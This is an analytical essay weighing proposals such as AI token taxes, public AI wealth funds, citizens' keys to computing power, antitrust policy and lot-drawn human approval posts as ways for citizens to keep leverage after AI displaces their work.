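Most citizens of democracies still have both jobs and votes, and they could use them now to secure something that would last after the jobs are gone. Politicians, researchers and AI companies have proposed taxes on AI, public funds, personal shares of computing power, tougher competition law and rules that require humans to hold certain posts. Several of these would make citizens richer, but it is harder to find one that would give them something rulers or owners couldn't easily take back.

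Payments are easier to take back than property rights or constitutional rights, because a government makes them under a budget or an ordinary law and the next government can reduce them, as Alaska's governor did with the oil dividend. People who own a house can live in it, rent it out or sell it, and can ask a court to stop an official from seizing it. Constitutional rights, such as a right to vote or to compensation for seized property, are stronger still, because an ordinary majority in parliament can't remove them. Even these rights protect people only while the powerful obey the constitution. Kuwait's emir, for example, suspended parts of his country's constitution in a day.

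### Taxing AI use

AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on those charges. If the rate were 10%, an American company that billed a customer in Lisbon €200 would owe Portugal €20. The company would probably raise its prices to recover some of the tax. The money goes to the customer's country, so Portugal could collect it without having a leading AI company of its own.

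A company could avoid some of the tax by reporting fewer tokens than its model used. This is hard to detect because the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways, and models produce hidden tokens while they reason. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies running the models check the numbers. If the check failed, the company would pay a standard amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods don't work yet. Google and some other cloud companies also make their own models, so they would be checking their own reports.

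Customers could avoid the tax too, by running a freely available model on their own computers, where nobody bills them for tokens. Governments might need an international register of advanced chips to find these customers.

The token tax would apply only to final use, so a business that bought AI to make something else wouldn't pay it. This answers the Cato Institute's (2026) objection that taxes on AI's inputs pile up as one company sells to the next. But a shipping company could also replace 1,000 clerks with AI agents and owe no token tax. The proposal would leave untaxed much of the AI work that displaces people.

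Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, while they still have reasons to look after citizens. They also suggest collecting it only once AI profits are enormous, to avoid discouraging investment. A parliament could do both by passing the law now and having it take effect later, but a later parliament could repeal it before anyone pays the tax.

Even if nobody could avoid it, a tax on AI tokens would give money to the government rather than to citizens. It could make the government less dependent on them, much as oil did in the Gulf. The best argument for the tax is that without new taxes there may be little to share. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they don't make a profit. A tax on AI may therefore be needed to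 pay for other safeguards, though it would do little by itself to keep citizens powerful.

How a government spends the money could make some difference to how much power citizens keep. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would spend it on building houses and infrastructure and on care for children and the elderly. Unlike a dividend, this would give some citizens work that other people would miss if those citizens went on strike.

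Another bill, from Senator Mark Kelly, shows how hard it is to decide what to tax. It would tax "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data (Leahey, 2026). If officials counted the data a model produced, a 1,700-word legal opinion would be about one unit and a ten-megabyte video about 1,000, even though the opinion might have replaced a day of a lawyer's work.

### What a government could save by cutting a dividend

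Suppose a country of ten million citizens collects $100 billion a year from a tax on AI and pays it all out, so each citizen gets $10,000. A new government wants to cut the dividend to $6,000 and spend the other $40 billion on its friends.

While citizens still do most of the work, they pay another $200 billion a year in ordinary taxes. If they respond to the cut with strikes and tax boycotts, the government might lose a fifth of that, or $40 billion. After AI has taken over most of the work, they pay only $10 billion, so the government might lose only $2 billion. In both cases the government spends an extra $5 billion on police.

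| Effect on the government's budget in a year | Citizens do most of the work | AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by cutting the dividend | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Lost to strikes and boycotts | −$40 billion | −$2 billion |
| Spent on extra police | −$5 billion | −$5 billion |
| Total | −$5 billion | +$33 billion |

Citizens are just as angry in the second case, but the government now gains by cutting the dividend. An earlier promise not to cut it would be no more credible than the promises of the rich in Acemoglu's model. A government that expected to lose office over the cut might still leave the dividend alone, so the dividend's safety depends on elections that can remove the government.

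If each citizen owned shares that paid $10,000 a year, and the constitution required full compensation for seized property, the government would gain nothing by seizing the shares. But it could still collect the same $40 billion by taxing the income from them at 40%. To prevent that, citizens would also need a constitutional limit on the tax, like the one that protected Virginia's slaveholders for ten years.

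### Public wealth funds

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, one of several ideas the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". According to passages quoted by Futurism, governments and AI companies would decide together where the fund's first money came from. The fund would invest in both AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to the US government, according to a Financial Times report described in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

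Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reports that his bill would take half the stock of the biggest AI companies as a one-time tax and put it in a national fund. Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) reports a survey in which 69% supported the idea.

The payments might be small, at least at first. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical essay, values Sanders's fund at $7 trillion, or about $20,000 for each American. If the fund paid out 3% of its value each year, Norway's guideline rate, each person would get about $600 a year. If it owned 5% of the same companies instead of half, each person would get about $60. Neither payment would replace a wage unless the companies became far more valuable. They could also lose value, and Futurism objects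 that the plan would tie people's welfare to the tech industry's booms and busts.

A bigger problem is who would control the shares. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, says the federal government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, so that it could block harmful decisions. *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, written for the LPE Project by the legal scholars who devised the tax, argues that this would give the public a voice inside the companies. But the government would cast the votes, so a president who no longer needed citizens' work would have a large say over the companies that had replaced that work.

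The government would also profit when the companies did, which might make it reluctant to regulate them. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want this kind of protection from regulation and Chinese competition.

Supporters of a fund could answer that independent trustees might hold its shares, or that each citizen might own some and vote them directly. The old owners would also find it harder to recover shares than to lobby away a tax. A fund could therefore protect citizens fairly well against the owners of AI companies, but it would protect them against their own government only if the government couldn't control it.

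The Gulf states show why that matters. Their governments already own AI companies, such as Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in Abu Dhabi, so they could share the profits without taxing anybody. But in Fast Company Middle East's *The AI dividend*, Asma Derja, founder of the Ethical AI Alliance, points out that somebody in power would first have to choose to spend the money that way. Another expert expects any payments to start with citizens, which would leave out most of the workforce. The payments also would not give citizens a way to remove their rulers.

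### A personal share of computing power

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also object that a government could later withhold payments. They propose giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could switch the portion on or lease it to someone else. They hope this would give people leverage similar to workers' power to withhold their labour.

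In an invented example, citizens' keys control 30% of a country's AI chips. Leila, the citizen of the canal state, now lives there and leases her share to a drug company for $800 a month. When the government cancels an election, she and half of the other key holders refuse to renew their leases, a form of pressure they couldn't apply if they only received a dividend. The country loses 15% of its AI computing power, and companies that run short complain to ministers.

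The proposal takes up a few sentences of a long paper on national security, and the paper doesn't explain how the keys would work. The chips would be in data centres that companies own and that soldiers or police can enter. If a government could replace the software that checked the keys, it could end the strike within hours. It could also let companies build new data centres without keys. If a country's computing power doubled every year and the keys covered only the original chips, the share that citizens control would fall from 30% to under 1% in five years.

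A chip that physically couldn't run without a key would be harder to bypass, and the law could require citizens' share to grow with the total. Both would have to be in place before citizens needed them, since a government that no longer depended on its citizens would have no reason to strengthen their keys.

Key holders would also face the usual problems of a strike, since many would need the rent and each would gain by leasing while others refused. Many might sell their keys outright. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who ended up owning the companies. A country could ban the sale of keys, as it bans the sale of votes, and limit how long a lease could last. Hendrycks and colleagues mention only activating and leasing, so they may have intended something like this.

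These are serious difficulties, but of the proposals here, this one comes closest to replacing the leverage workers would lose. A property right would protect citizens better if it brought in money and also let them stop something powerful people needed.

### Keeping AI companies in competition

An AI company can threaten to cut off a country's access only if the country has no other supplier to turn to. Carvalho therefore proposes using competition law to limit companies' political power as well as high prices. Regulators would block mergers and prevent the leading companies from acting together, so that customers could easily switch suppliers.

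This would revive an old purpose of American competition law. When Senator John Sherman argued for the Sherman Act of 1890, he compared control over an industry to "a kingly prerogative". Since the 1970s regulators have concentrated on whether a merger would harm consumers, so they could easily miss other kinds of power. In one of Carvalho's examples, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits. The companies might be in different industries, so a regulator looking at one market at a time would see nothing unusual. Carvalho wants regulators to measure control across the whole economy.

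The strongest objection comes from Carvalho's own argument that the rich would stop needing workers, which holds no matter how many companies sell the machines. Machines from ten competing suppliers might replace workers faster than machines from one, since they would be cheaper. Competition protects people as customers, but citizens without an income would soon be unable to buy much.

Competition policy could still keep the powerful from uniting. Carvalho expects AI companies to lobby hard against it, and thinks citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite to get it adopted. If elections still matter, voters are useful allies to the rival groups. The policy doesn't give citizens anything of their own, but it may make it harder for one group to take away what they have. A government that owned half of every AI company would have less reason to make those companies compete.

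### Posts that only people can hold

A law could require a person to approve certain acts of government, such as arrests, the use of force against a crowd or the removal of someone's citizenship. It would also have to protect people who refused to give approval. A ruler would then still need somebody's cooperation for these acts, even if machines could do the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues support a version of this for war. They think commanders can let AI handle many smaller engagements, but that the most serious attacks should require explicit human approval. Their aim is to stop a machine's error from starting a war, not to protect citizens from their own government. They also warn that events may move so fast that the person in charge clicks "accept, accept, accept" without thinking.

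Even if officials had time to think, a ruler who chose them could pick loyal ones. Suppose the law requires approval from at least nine of twelve officials, drawn by lot from thousands. If each has a one-in-four chance of agreeing to an unlawful order and they decide independently, the order gets through about once in 2,500 attempts. People under pressure don't decide independently, so the protection would be weaker in practice. But the lottery would make it much harder to prepare a loyal group in advance.

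Carvalho would go further and choose some legislators and minor officials by lot from the whole population, as Athens chose most of its officials. People chosen this way would owe nothing to campaign donors, but they would know less than experienced politicians. Carvalho thinks this will matter less once AI can provide the expertise. However, citizens who relied on AI for advice would depend on whoever had trained it.

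Armed forces have a strong reason to remove these posts, since a person who stops to think may lose to a faster machine. This objection is much weaker for policing, because a government won't lose a war by waiting an hour for twelve people to approve the use of force against a protest. The machines must also be built to enforce the rule. If a drone fires whenever the president's office sends the right code, a law requiring twelve signatures won't stop it, and a court can only rule afterwards that the president broke the law.

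### What governments have enacted so far

Many of these ideas were still proposals in late 2026. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) described governments as eager to tax AI but unsure what to tax. Cohn (2026), in *States introduce AI tax changes*, reported that some American state lawmakers had introduced AI tax bills. President Trump told reporters that making the public partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. But Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares.

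No country seems to have enacted a token tax, a citizens' fund built from AI companies' shares, or personal shares of computing power. Some older laws are fairly similar to other parts of the proposals.

| Proposal | Closest thing in force by late 2026 | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Value-added tax on AI subscriptions in Europe | It is a general sales tax that businesses can usually reclaim |
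| Public AI fund | Oil funds in Norway and Alaska; US government stakes in Intel and IBM | The funds don't depend on AI, and the stakes pay citizens no dividend |
| Personal share of computing power | Nothing comparable | |
| Competition policy against political power | The Sherman Act; Britain's digital markets law of 2024 | Regulators mostly consider competition and consumers |
| Human posts | Soldiers' duty to refuse criminal orders in Germany; EU limits on fully automated decisions | Neither gives officials a general power to block the state's use of force |

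The German rule dates from 1956, when West Germany was building a new army after the crimes of the Nazi period. It forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. But it doesn't require the army to keep any soldiers, so a government could replace them with drones without breaking the rule.
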